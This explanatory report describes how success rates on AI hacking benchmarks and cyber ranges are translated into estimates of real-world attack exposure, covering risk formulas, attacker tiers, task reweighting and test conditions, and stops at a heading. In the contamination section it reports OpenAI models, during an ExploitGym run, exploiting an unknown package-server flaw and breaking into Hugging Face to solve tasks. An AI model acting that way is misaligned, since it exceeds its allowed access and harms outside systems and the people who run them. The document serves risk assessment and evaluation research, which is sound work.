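# From benchmark success rates to estimates of real-world attack exposure

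## What a benchmark success rate says, and what an exposure estimate needs

AI companies, government institutes and academic groups test AI models on benchmarks, which are collections of hacking and biology tasks. The headline result is a success rate, the share of tasks or repeated trials that a model completes under stated conditions. Security teams, developers and regulators usually want to know how many real targets attackers could hit with the model's help, how often, and how much damage would follow. This estimate combines benchmark results with data on the software in use, on attackers and their costs, and on past losses. The method is most developed for cyber attacks, so the basic vocabulary comes from computer security, but the same arithmetic applies to biological misuse.

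### What "60%" measures

"Solves 60% of tasks" can describe two different results. A model may have completed 60 of 100 separate tasks, in which case the figure is an average over the tasks the benchmark's makers chose. Or it may have completed a single task in six of ten attempts, in which case the figure describes only that task. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, an April 2026 model, carried out a full 32-step attack on one simulated corporate network in 6 of 10 trials. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a success probability of about 0.60 on that network. Ten trials give only an imprecise estimate. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which succeeded in two of ten, the paper gives an exact confidence interval of roughly 0.03 to 0.56. The same method gives about 0.26 to 0.88 for six in ten.

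A benchmark success rate doesn't account for how many computers run each program. For example, a hypothetical benchmark might contain ten security flaws, each in a different program, and a model that can exploit six of them would have a success rate of 60%. If those six programs run on 1,000 computers each and the other four on 1 million each, the model can attack 6,000 of about 4 million machines, or 0.15%. If the installation counts were swapped, the success rate would still be 60%, but the model could attack more than 99% of the machines.

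### Vulnerabilities, exploits and exposure

*Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) defines a vulnerability as a flaw in software or hardware that creates a security weakness, and an exploit as code that takes advantage of one or more vulnerabilities to infect, disrupt or take control of a computer. The paper notes that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit for it are separate tasks that require different skills. A high score on one is therefore weak evidence of ability at the other.

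A zero-day is a vulnerability unknown to the vendor, so no patch (a software update that fixes the flaw) exists for it. An n-day is a vulnerability that the vendor has known about for some number of days. The vendor typically releases a patch after a delay, and users install it after a further delay. A model that exploits n-days well therefore endangers only systems whose owners have not yet installed the patch.

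Exposure is the number of real systems that an attacker could reach and exploit over a stated period. To estimate it, an analyst needs to know how many systems run the affected software, how many of those an attacker can reach, and how many remain unpatched. The period matters because the number of unpatched systems falls as operators install patches.

The baseline is the estimated level of attacks and harm without meaningful help from AI, and uplift is the change from that baseline when attackers have a given AI capability. Published baselines differ, so uplift figures measured from different baselines can't be compared directly. Google's safety framework measures uplift from a world without generative AI, and OpenAI's biological threshold measures it from the tools available in 2021. Halstead and Righetti asked their survey respondents to assume no further improvement in AI, so their baseline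 already includes whatever help attackers were getting from AI in 2025.

### The four-factor formula

Most cyber risk models of this kind rest on one multiplication:

**expected annual harm = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × harm per success**

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) uses these four risk factors in nine models built at SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation. Anterola and colleagues merge the first two factors into a single attack volume.

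Suppose 200 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $400,000. These invented numbers give 100 successes and $40 million in losses a year. Now suppose the attackers gain access to a model with a 60% success rate on some benchmark. Using 60% as the real-world success rate would give annual losses of $480 million, twelve times the baseline. But in real networks the model might raise the success rate only to 8%, which would bring losses to $64 million, an uplift of $24 million. If the same model, with the same benchmark score, also drew in another 200 attackers of the same ability, losses would be $128 million and the uplift $88 million.

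Analysts normally carry out this multiplication for each type of attack separately and add up the results:

**uplift in harm = sum over attack types of (expected harm with AI − baseline expected harm)**

They have good reason to keep the types apart, because multiplying the overall averages understates the harm if the attackers who succeed most often also choose the richest victims.

A benchmark bears on the four factors very unevenly.

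| Risk factor | Evidence from a benchmark | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | Indirect: how much skill the model replaces | Crime and intelligence data, motives, access to the model |
| Attempts per attacker | Indirect: time and cost per trial, where testers record them | Labour, infrastructure, supply of targets |
| Probability of success | Direct, for the steps tested | Untested steps, active defenders, patching |
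| Harm per success | None | Loss records, insurance data, case studies |

Even the probability of success depends only partly on benchmark performance. An attack is usually a chain of phases, and Anterola and colleagues compute its overall probability of success by multiplying the probabilities for each phase, each conditional on success in all earlier phases. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a benchmark measures a success rate of 0.60 for one phase and that three untested phases each succeed half the time. The full attack then succeeds in 0.60 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 7.5%, of attempts.

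Exposure affects the formula in two places. It limits how many targets are worth attempting, and the probability of success depends partly on the share of attempted systems that are still vulnerable. If an analyst counts only attempts against vulnerable systems, discounting the probability of success for patching would count patching twice.

### Attacker tiers

A hobbyist and an intelligence service differ in all four factors, so risk models sort attackers into tiers. The common starting point is the five classes of "operational capacity" in a 2024 report by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation. The table follows Halstead and Righetti's summary of those classes, and the rough counts of actors come from their own small survey.

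| Tier | Comparable operation | Time | Budget up to | Example | Number of actors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One person with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers | About 1 million |
| 2 | One broadly capable person | Several weeks | $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | 10,000–100,000 |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Well-known criminal groups | 100–1,000 |
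| 4 | 100 people from varied professions, with state resources | A year | $10 million | North Korea, Iran | 10–50 |
| 5 | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art | Years | $1 billion | United States, China, Russia | About 5 |

The populations shrink quickly on the way up, and this makes movement between tiers important. If a model let just 1% of 50,000 tier-2 hackers work at the level of tier 3, it would add 500 actors to a tier that now holds somewhere between 100 and 1,000. (The 1% is invented.)

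Published models label the tiers differently, and the labels are not interchangeable. RAND's OC1 to OC5 describe operations. Halstead and Righetti's TA1 to TA5 describe threat actors by the most demanding operation they can manage, so a TA5 state can also run cheap OC1 operations. They also count each state as one actor, however many hacking teams it employs. Murray and colleagues apply RAND's OC labels to attack scenarios. Anterola and colleagues use AT1 to AT5 and warn that these are not equivalent to RAND's classes, because RAND was describing attackers who try to steal model weights from AI companies, while the AT tiers describe people who use AI against third parties. An analyst will understate the volume of attacks if they take the number of attackers from a source that counts China as one attacker and the attempts per attacker from a source that counts each hacking team separately.

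### Who uses the estimates, and against what thresholds

Murray and colleagues name four groups that could use risk estimates. Defenders can direct effort to the attacks where AI helps most, and evaluators can see which missing benchmark would remove the most uncertainty. AI companies need the estimates to decide whether and how to release a model, and policymakers need them to set limits in terms of harm. Companies now mostly use "if-then" rules, which trigger safeguards when a test result exceeds some level. Murray and colleagues object that these rules don't measure risk itself, so nobody can say how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the reduction is enough.

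The rules come in two types. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses one type, capability thresholds, which are based on what a model can do. A model reaches the High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets. It reaches the Critical level if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened, critical real-world systems without human intervention, or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets given only a high-level goal.

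Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, uses an outcome threshold instead. Under version 3.1, of 17 April 2026, a model reaches the framework's only cyber level if it provides enough uplift with high-impact attacks to result in "additional expected harm at severe scale". Testers can check a capability threshold in a laboratory, but an outcome threshold also requires assumptions about attackers, targets and losses, even if no one writes them down as a formula. Anterola and colleagues point out that the same model could therefore meet OpenAI's High level without reaching Google's.

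*Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 1 September, reports that Astra was the first OpenAI model judged to meet the company's Critical capability threshold. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those tasks in training, OpenAI built a newer set from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. In expert-led tests, Astra also found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working exploit chains. These results are strong evidence of capability, but they do not show how many people would attempt such attacks or what a successful attack would cost, and the threshold does not require that information.

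OpenAI does consider harm at an earlier stage of its framework, when it chooses which capabilities to track. It counts harm as severe when thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or when economic losses reach hundreds of billions of dollars. California's SB 53, a law that requires large AI developers to publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, sets a far lower threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. As Anterola and colleagues note, the dollar figure applies to a single incident, so it can't be compared directly with an annual total. An expected harm of $1 billion a year could mean a thousand incidents of $1 million each, all far below the statutory figure, or a 1% yearly chance of one $100 billion catastrophe.

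The frameworks keep changing. OpenAI applied the April 2025 wording to Astra after announcing in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would revise the framework. Its separate *Frontier Governance Framework*, for California and EU law, partly overlaps with the older one. Anthropic had no cyber threshold as of July 2026, according to Anterola and colleagues. Version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy described a worrying level of cyber capability but left the exact threshold open, and version 3.0, of February 2026, dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for hacking ability, but its policy does not commit it to applying safeguards when a model reaches a given result.

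### The case against reading scores as risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, made the best-known argument that benchmark scores measure the wrong thing. Risk assessment traditionally involves identifying a hazard and analysing its frequency and consequences. Choosing a task to test identifies a hazard. Running a model on the task provides part of the frequency analysis, since attackers are more likely to adopt a tool that works. But adoption also depends on whether the tool cuts costs, scales to many victims, needs little skill and gets past existing defences. The consequences depend on who adopts it, whether it makes new kinds of attack possible and how many new attackers it enables.

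Their main example is phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal credentials or money. Researchers had shown that language models write effective phishing emails. Yet the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable rise in reported phishing in 2023, the first full year after ChatGPT's release. An industry group, the Anti-Phishing Working Group, saw a sudden drop after March 2023, which it attributed to the closure of a free domain-name service. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the email was probably never the bottleneck. This is plausible, but counts of reported attacks measure volume and give little evidence of whether each attack now succeeds more often or takes more money. They also acknowledge that attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the tools.

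They also ran their own test, using 100 realistic technical questions that an attacker might ask a chatbot. GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro complied with at least 90% of them and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still rated the risk as moderate, because the help sped up familiar techniques without producing large savings or many new attackers. That rating applies only to the models of the time, because a model that finds and exploits zero-days unaided changes the cost and skill required, two of the factors on their list.

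They consider the objection that nobody can reliably predict which capabilities will become threatening, so broad testing is valuable as an early warning. They concede that any risk framework will miss things, but answer that researchers with limited time still have to set priorities. The two positions are compatible, because wide testing can show where a capability has appeared, and researchers can then model the risk of the cases that look most harmful.

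Halstead and Righetti accept that a weak score does not prove a model safe and that a strong one does not prove it too risky. They reply that a risk model is needed to interpret the score, and they built one for self-spreading malware to show how. Swanda seems to agree, having since joined Murray and colleagues as a co-author. The interpretation is only as good as the evidence linking a score to each factor in the risk model, and much of that evidence is still expert judgement. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions, but they do claim that explicit numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, two analysts whose totals differ tenfold can check whether they disagree about the number of attackers or the harm per success, then look for data that would settle it.

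## Which real targets the test tasks represent

A benchmark score can inform an exposure estimate only to the extent that the tasks resemble the systems attackers go after. Pollsters face a similar problem when the people who answer their questions differ from the electorate, and their solution carries over to AI testing. It has five steps:

1. Name the target population, meaning the real systems, vulnerabilities or attack attempts that the estimate is about.
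2. List the filters through which tasks entered the benchmark.
3. Sort the tasks and the target population into the same categories and compare the shares.
4. Reweight the results, which means averaging the success rates by category, using each category's share of the target population instead of its share of the benchmark.
5. Work out how far the categories with no tasks could move the answer.

A target population needs to specify a kind of object and a period, as in "vulnerabilities that attackers exploit in internet-facing products during 2027". An analyst can then look up last year's equivalents and sort them, which "real-world software" is too vague to allow. The right choice of population depends on who needs the estimate. A browser maker may care only about flaws in its own browser, while a regulator may want to include every product that hospitals use.

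### How tasks enter a benchmark

A benchmark's sampling frame is the list from which its makers drew the tasks. A flaw missing from that list cannot become a task, however many tasks they draw.

Five well-known hacking benchmarks draw their tasks from quite different sources. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) uses capture-the-flag competitions, in which teams break into purpose-built systems to retrieve a secret string. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) builds its tasks from 40 reports of flaws for which companies paid outside researchers "bug bounties". *CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) starts from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), the largest of the five, draws on OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that feeds random inputs to open-source programs to find ones that make them fail. The model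 must reproduce such failures from a written description. In *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026), the model is given an input that triggers a flaw and must produce a working exploit.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Rule for choosing tasks | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 40 | Challenges from four competitions, 2022–2024, spread over six skills and many levels of difficulty | 2024: no unaided success where the fastest human team needed more than 11 minutes |
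| BountyBench | 40 flaws in 25 systems | Open-source projects with public reports that earned $10 to $30,485 | 2025: 67.5% for exploiting a given flaw, 12.5% for finding one, with up to three attempts |
| CVE-Bench | 40 | Critical flaws in free, open-source web applications, published from 1 May to 14 June 2024 | February 2026: 90%, on version 1.0 |
| CyberGym | 1,507 in 188 projects | Memory errors that OSS-Fuzz found, 2017 to April 2025 | 2025: 22%, on a 300-task subset |
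| ExploitGym | 898 | 520 flaws in OSS-Fuzz projects, 185 in Chrome's V8 engine, 193 in the Linux kernel | May 2026: 17.5%, with standard defences off |

The 2024 and 2025 scores come from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, and they are badly out of date as measures of what AI can do. On CVE-Bench, for example, the best score was 13% in March 2025, and *CyberEvolver* (2026) lists a 90% result for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex from eleven months later. These scores are only roughly comparable, because at least one published evaluation ran only 34 of the 40 tasks, and later versions of the benchmark changed what counts as a success.

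These benchmarks tend to leave out the same kinds of software. What they include is almost always open source, since researchers need a copy they can inspect, install and share. It also has to run in a container, a sealed software environment that behaves the same way on different machines. Zhu and colleagues left out flaws that exist on only one platform, such as Windows, and flaws they could not reproduce. Each flaw they kept took 5 to 24 hours of work, which helps explain why the benchmark has only 40. ExploitGym has no tasks for Windows, iOS or Android. Firewalls and other network appliances are also hard to include because they usually run the vendor's own closed software, which seldom runs in a container. Older flaws can be difficult too. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a 920-task benchmark that also covers repair, found that many historical flaws belong to environments such as Ubuntu 16.04,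 where today's agents cannot run without extra work.

Scoring is much easier when a fix is known. In CyberGym, an input succeeds if it crashes the unpatched program but not the patched one. Benchmarks of this type therefore contain only flaws that have already been patched, and they miss products whose makers never issued a patch. Scoring must also be automatic. CyberGym relies on sanitizers, which halt a program when it misuses memory, so it contains only memory errors, mainly in C and C++ programs. ExploitGym counts only attacks that run code without authorisation. A flaw that lets a stranger skip a login page would not fit either benchmark, because it causes no crash and may not involve running unauthorised code.

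Filters bias a benchmark's sample of targets most when they depend on the ability that the benchmark measures. Some candidate flaws for ExploitGym came without an input to trigger them. Wang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the inputs, checked them by hand and kept only the flaws for which the model had succeeded. The remaining tasks are therefore probably easier for similar models than the original list was.

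### CISA's list as a comparison

An analyst can see what the filters removed by comparing the tasks with a list of flaws that attackers have used in real attacks. The usual choice is the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. US federal civilian agencies must fix each listed flaw by a set date. The catalogue had 1,814 entries in early December 2026, according to *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*, a page on the security news site 0dayNews. The table compares ExploitGym with the product counts on the site's *Vendors* page.

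| Product | Share of ExploitGym tasks | Share of CISA's list |
|---|---|---|
| Linux kernel | 21.5% (193) | 1.8% (32) |
| V8 | 20.6% (185) | 2.2% (40) |
| Other open-source programs from OSS-Fuzz | 57.9% (520) | No count available |
| Windows, including its Win32k component | 0% | 10.9% (197) |
| Microsoft Office | 0% | 1.7% (30) |

V8 and the Linux kernel account for 42% of ExploitGym's tasks but only 4% of the list. ExploitGym's makers wanted difficult and important targets, and a flaw in V8 can affect a huge number of people, so this doesn't make it a bad benchmark. But its overall success rate is an average over a mix of products very different from the mix attackers exploit.

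The full catalogue is a poor guide to next year's targets because it includes 69 flaws in Internet Explorer and Flash Player, which their makers have discontinued. Recent additions are a better guide. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) counted 324 of them, from 123 vendors, between 1 January and 27 November 2026. Microsoft (41), Cisco (22), Apple, Fortinet, Ivanti, Adobe, Citrix and Mitel account for 108 of these, or a third. These eight companies sell mostly closed-source products, so the open-source filter alone excludes roughly a third of the recent additions, and probably more, since many of the other vendors sell closed products too.

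The kinds of flaw differ as well. On 6 December, seven entries in the catalogue had deadlines that had not yet passed. Six concerned authentication, authorisation or permissions, and the seventh disclosed information. CyberGym, which focuses on memory errors, could not have included any of them. This is a tiny snapshot. Wang and colleagues also reasonably defend their focus by citing reports from Google, Microsoft and Mozilla that memory errors make up more than 70% of high-severity vulnerabilities. But those companies make browsers and operating systems, and attackers also target business software with weak access checks. The flaws differ in severity too. CVE-Bench accepts only those that score at least 9 out of 10 on the standard severity scale, while according to GCVE's *kev catalogs* (2026), only 35% of CISA's entries score that high.

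CISA's list can include only exploitation that somebody noticed, and other organisations notice different cases. In September 2026, GCVE counted 1,726 entries on CISA's list and 2,803 on one from Previdian. CISA also lists a flaw once whether attackers used it against ten systems or ten million, so its list is better for studying which vulnerabilities attackers exploit than how many machines they can reach. Any set of weights should carry a date because the mix of listed flaws changes quickly. CISA added 152 flaws between August and 27 November 2026, compared with 72 in the same months of 2025, and Cisco's count for the year to date tripled.

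### Reweighting the success rate

Once tasks and targets are in the same categories, the calculation is short:

**reweighted success rate = sum over categories of (share of target population × success rate in that category)**

Suppose a benchmark has 80 web-application tasks and 20 network-appliance tasks. An agent solves 56 of the web tasks (70%) and 4 of the appliance tasks (20%), for an overall rate of 60%. If the target population is 30% web applications and 70% appliances, the reweighted rate is 0.30 × 70% + 0.70 × 20% = 35%. The overall rate overstates the agent's success against this population by 25 percentage points because the benchmark has a larger share of web applications.

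The new figure is also much less certain. Four successes in 20 give an exact 95% interval of about 6% to 44% for the true rate. Even if the web result is exactly right, that range puts the reweighted rate anywhere from 25% to 52%. The web result's interval, about 59% to 80%, shifts the reweighted rate by only three points in either direction.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the appliance tasks, because they carry 70% of the weight and there are only 20 of them. If the testers could choose their 100 tasks again, about 67 appliance tasks and 33 web tasks would give the most precise estimate. The standard error, a measure of the typical sampling error, would fall from about 6.5 to 4.2 percentage points. Benchmark makers can plan this way only if they specify the target population before they collect tasks.

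### Categories with no tasks

Reweighting can't fill an empty category, because there is no success rate to put into the formula. An analyst can still calculate the result for the two extremes, in which the agent fails against every target in the category or succeeds against all of them. If the untested share of the population is *u* and the success rate on the rest is *r*, then:

**lowest possible rate = (1 − u) × r**

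**highest possible rate = (1 − u) × r + u**

The upper and lower bounds always differ by *u*, the share of targets for which the benchmark has no tasks. Suppose 20% of the population in the invented example are mobile phones, which the benchmark doesn't test, and the other 80% keeps its 30:70 mix and its rate of 35%. The overall rate then lies between 28% and 48%, a range of 20 points. Running more web and appliance tasks would not narrow that range. Allowing for the small number of appliance tasks widens it to between 20% and 61%.

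An analyst can narrow the range by making a stated assumption. If phones are no harder than appliances and no easier than web applications, the agent's success rate on them lies between 20% and 70%, and the overall rate lies between 32% and 42%. Readers who doubt the assumption can use the wider range. Analysts rarely say when they drop an empty category, but leaving out phones also assumes that the agent's success rate on them equals its overall rate on the other targets.

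With real data, the bounds can be too wide to use. In ExploitGym, Claude Mythos Preview exploited 20.5% of the V8 flaws and 6.2% of the Linux kernel flaws. Weighted by their shares of CISA's full list, these results contribute about 0.6 percentage points to an overall rate. If programs like those in OSS-Fuzz made up another 10% of the list (an invented figure), and Mythos Preview's 20.6% success rate on such programs applied to them, the rate for the whole list would lie between 3% and 89%. The range is this wide because ExploitGym doesn't test most of the products on the list. An analyst should choose a narrower population, such as exploitable flaws in V8, or find other tests for the missing products.

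### When tasks within a category are unrepresentative

Reweighting corrects each category's share, but it assumes that the tasks in a category resemble the real targets in that category. This assumption can fail badly. If the 20 appliance tasks in the invented example all involved one old router model, the 35% figure would be wrong no matter how carefully the analyst had measured the 70% weight.

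In CyberGym, two of the agents tested in 2025 did best on flaws that very short inputs could trigger. They succeeded only about 10% of the time when the known triggering input was longer than 100 bytes, as it was for 65.7% of the tasks. An analyst who sorted the tasks by product would miss this pattern. If the real flaws in a product tend to need longer inputs than the test tasks did, the reweighted rate will be too high. Wang and colleagues resampled their tasks to balance projects and types of crash, and their conclusions held. This is good evidence about how the models compare, but resampling provides no information about flaws that OSS-Fuzz never finds.

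Within ExploitGym's V8 tasks, agents also did better on flaws that people had reported than on those that Google's automated testing had found. Wang and colleagues suggest that people tend to report more serious flaws with a clearer route to an attack. An analyst could split V8 into two categories by how the flaws were found and reweight again, but each category would have fewer tasks, which would widen the interval around its success rate. Splitting is worthwhile when success rates differ a lot between the categories and the analyst knows their shares in the population.

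Cybench selects tasks to cover a wide range of difficulty, from challenges that the fastest human team solved in 2 minutes to one that took almost 25 hours. A model's score therefore depends heavily on how many tasks there are at each level. No one has shown that real targets have the same spread of difficulty.

Even the definition of success has to match the population. Mythos Preview captured the secret string in 226 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (25%), but in 69 of those it used a different flaw from the one it was given. The official score counts only the other 157 (17.5%). That score is the better figure for judging whether a particular vulnerability is dangerous, but 25% is closer to the chances of an attacker who will use any flaw that gets them in.

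The choice of denominator also affects the success rate, because some ExploitGym flaws may be impossible to exploit, and nobody knows how many. All the agents together, including some with six hours per task instead of two, solved 239 tasks. Mythos Preview's 157 successes are 66% of that number. An estimate that starts from CISA's list needs the share of exploitable vulnerabilities that the model can exploit, rather than the share of all vulnerabilities, because attackers have already exploited every flaw on the list.

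### Tasks that predate the training data

Most benchmark tasks come from public records, and AI companies train models on large parts of the internet. If a model's training data includes the description of a flaw, its patch or a published exploit, the model may have partly memorized the answer. Researchers call this contamination. It can make the model's score higher than it would be on new flaws.

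One way to look for training-data contamination is to compare a model's results on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. Wang and colleagues did this for four models on CyberGym and found no statistically significant difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, reproduced 11.9% of the older flaws and 12.5% of the newer ones. GPT-4.1's rate fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, but there were only 142 newer tasks and 8 successes on them, so the test could easily have missed a real effect. The result also applies only to those four models. CyberGym has been public since 2025, so developers of later models may have trained on discussion of the benchmark.

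Fresh tasks are the obvious remedy, but they work only until models are trained on more recent data. Nearly half of Cybench's tasks appeared after December 2023, when the training data of all but one of the tested models ended, but they predate the training data of today's models. The V8 set that OpenAI built for Astra will age in the same way. *CWE-bench* (2026) instead inserts flaws into real open-source projects and holds back 150 of its 250 tasks, so no published fix exists for a model to memorize. However, inserted flaws may differ from those that programmers create by accident, which weakens the link to a target population.

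Whether contamination biases an estimate depends on the target population. An attacker who uses a model against old, unpatched systems benefits from what the model remembers about old flaws, so that memory is part of its real capability. A score that relies on memory is misleading when the targets are new. By KBY Technologies' count, 231 of the 324 flaws that CISA added to its list in 2026 have identifiers from 2026, and only 42 have identifiers from 2023 or earlier. For a model whose training data ended in 2025, a score on older tasks is therefore weak evidence about at least 71% of those 324 flaws.

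Answers can also leak during a test. Decipher's *Inside ExploitGym* (2026) reports that OpenAI models taking the benchmark in July 2026, with limited internet access, exploited a previously unknown flaw in a package server and then broke into the AI platform Hugging Face to try to solve the tasks. ExploitGym's designers had foreseen a milder version of this problem, so a second AI agent reads the record of each successful run and rejects those that copied a public exploit or used an unrelated flaw. The better of two such judges agreed with human experts on all 58 runs that the experts had also labelled.

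### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of its tasks. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing the tests* that many public benchmarks were saturated by July 2026. David Slater, co-founder of the security testing firm Armadin, said the firm's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and that by late 2025 his team considered those tests "useless".

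Benchmarks that a model solves completely still have some use for an exposure estimate. A model that solves all 40 tasks in a benchmark probably succeeds on at least 91% of tasks of the same kind, by the exact method used earlier. But reweighting the categories no longer changes the estimate, because they are all at 100%. The remaining uncertainty is about categories with no tasks and real targets that are harder than the test versions, and a perfect score provides no evidence about either.

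A saturated benchmark also can't measure further progress. Murray and colleagues link their risk factors to scores on Cybench and BountyBench, and the top of their scale is a model that reliably solves every task in both. A later model that can do much more will get the same scores and the same estimated risk. Benchmark makers usually respond by adding harder tasks, which restores the differences between models but changes which targets the tasks represent. Tasks chosen for their difficulty leave out the easy targets, so a model that scores low on them may still be almost certain to succeed against a poorly maintained system.

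## How test conditions differ from real attacks

A benchmark's success rate can distort an exposure estimate even if its tasks match the real targets perfectly, because testers set conditions that attackers don't face. If testers tell the model where a flaw is, start it inside the network or leave out the defenders, the score will be too high for most real attacks. If they cut runs short to save money or allow only one try, the score will be too low for attackers who can run the model longer or try again. An analyst has no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

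### A 32-step attack on a simulated company

A cyber range is a simulated network in which a model must carry out a multi-step attack. Anterola and colleagues consider one range, The Last Ones, the best available public proxy for autonomous attack capability. The UK government's AI Security Institute built it, and Folkerts and colleagues described it in a 2026 paper. The institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the network has about 20 computers in four sections and that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to take it over. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from scouting to full control, along a route that the testers planted. Nobody defends the network, and setting off an alert has no consequences. Each run may use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

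The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished 2 of 10 runs according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026), but 3 of 10 according to the AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which also reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10.

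| Model | Full attacks completed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 7–65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

These intervals are too wide to rank the models reliably. If two models were equally good, a gap at least as large as the one between 2 in ten and 6 in ten would still appear about one time in six. The intervals also reflect only random variation between runs on this one network, not how results would vary across other companies' networks.

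The earlier version of Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, although it finished the whole attack in only 3 of 10 runs (30%). The seven unfinished runs must have averaged about 18 steps. The 30% completion rate is the right input for a risk model if harm comes only with control of the whole network. If an attacker can already steal valuable data at step 18, that rate understates the risk, and the analyst needs the share of runs that reached that step.

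The institute has since built harder ranges. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports results on the hardest, which has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12, which gives an interval of about 74% to 100% for its true success rate. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A setup error gave the model a head start, and no security team was watching. The testers had also turned off its cyber safeguards, so the result overstates what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

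### Hints and starting access

A hint is any information about the target that testers provide but a real attacker would have to discover. Hints can greatly increase a model's success rate. In an early experiment cited in *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* (2026), GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of known flaws when given their descriptions and 7% without them. Current models do far better without hints, so the size of that gap is out of date.

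A test that supplies a description of the flaw is realistic for n-day attacks, because attackers can usually read a public description. No such description exists for a zero-day, so the same test gives too high a score.

Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, tried to remove the hints. They built 300 servers, each running one vulnerable program and either one or three secure ones. The model received only the server's network address and common security tools, and had to gain control of the server within 40 minutes or 40 steps. The best of the 19 models, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.5, broke into almost 70% of the servers, and the weakest into about 11%. The extra secure programs made little difference. All 19 models date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are a poor guide to what the best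 models can do now.

The 32-step range gives the model a different advantage, because the attacker is already inside. To estimate the chance of a complete attack, an analyst has to multiply the range result by the chance of getting in. If an attacker can get in through either phishing or a software flaw, Anterola and colleagues combine the two routes as follows:

**chance of getting in = 1 − (1 − chance by phishing) × (1 − chance by software flaw)**

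If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting in through phishing and an independent 5% chance through a software flaw (both figures are invented), the attacker gets in 14.5% of the time. If the attacker then succeeds 60% of the time, as on the test range, the whole attack succeeds 8.7% of the time, about a seventh of the range score. The range score needs no such correction when the attacker is a dishonest employee who already has access.

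### Finding flaws and exploiting them

When a test supplies the flaw, its score measures only the ability to exploit flaws, not the ability to find them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence on Mythos Preview and reached different conclusions about the two abilities.

Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks of exploit writing into one index. The newer version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two models had looked equal in early comparisons, partly because some testers used a weaker, earlier version of Mythos Preview and partly because many of the benchmarks were nearly saturated.

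The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview to secure their own software. At 21 notable organisations, the number of newly recorded high-severity and critical flaws was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But the programme also included up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much spending. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in finding flaws is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and assesses more accurately which flaws are serious.

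A jump in exploit writing makes n-days more dangerous, but the evidence doesn't support applying the same seven-month jump to zero-day discovery in a risk model.

### Tools and computing budget

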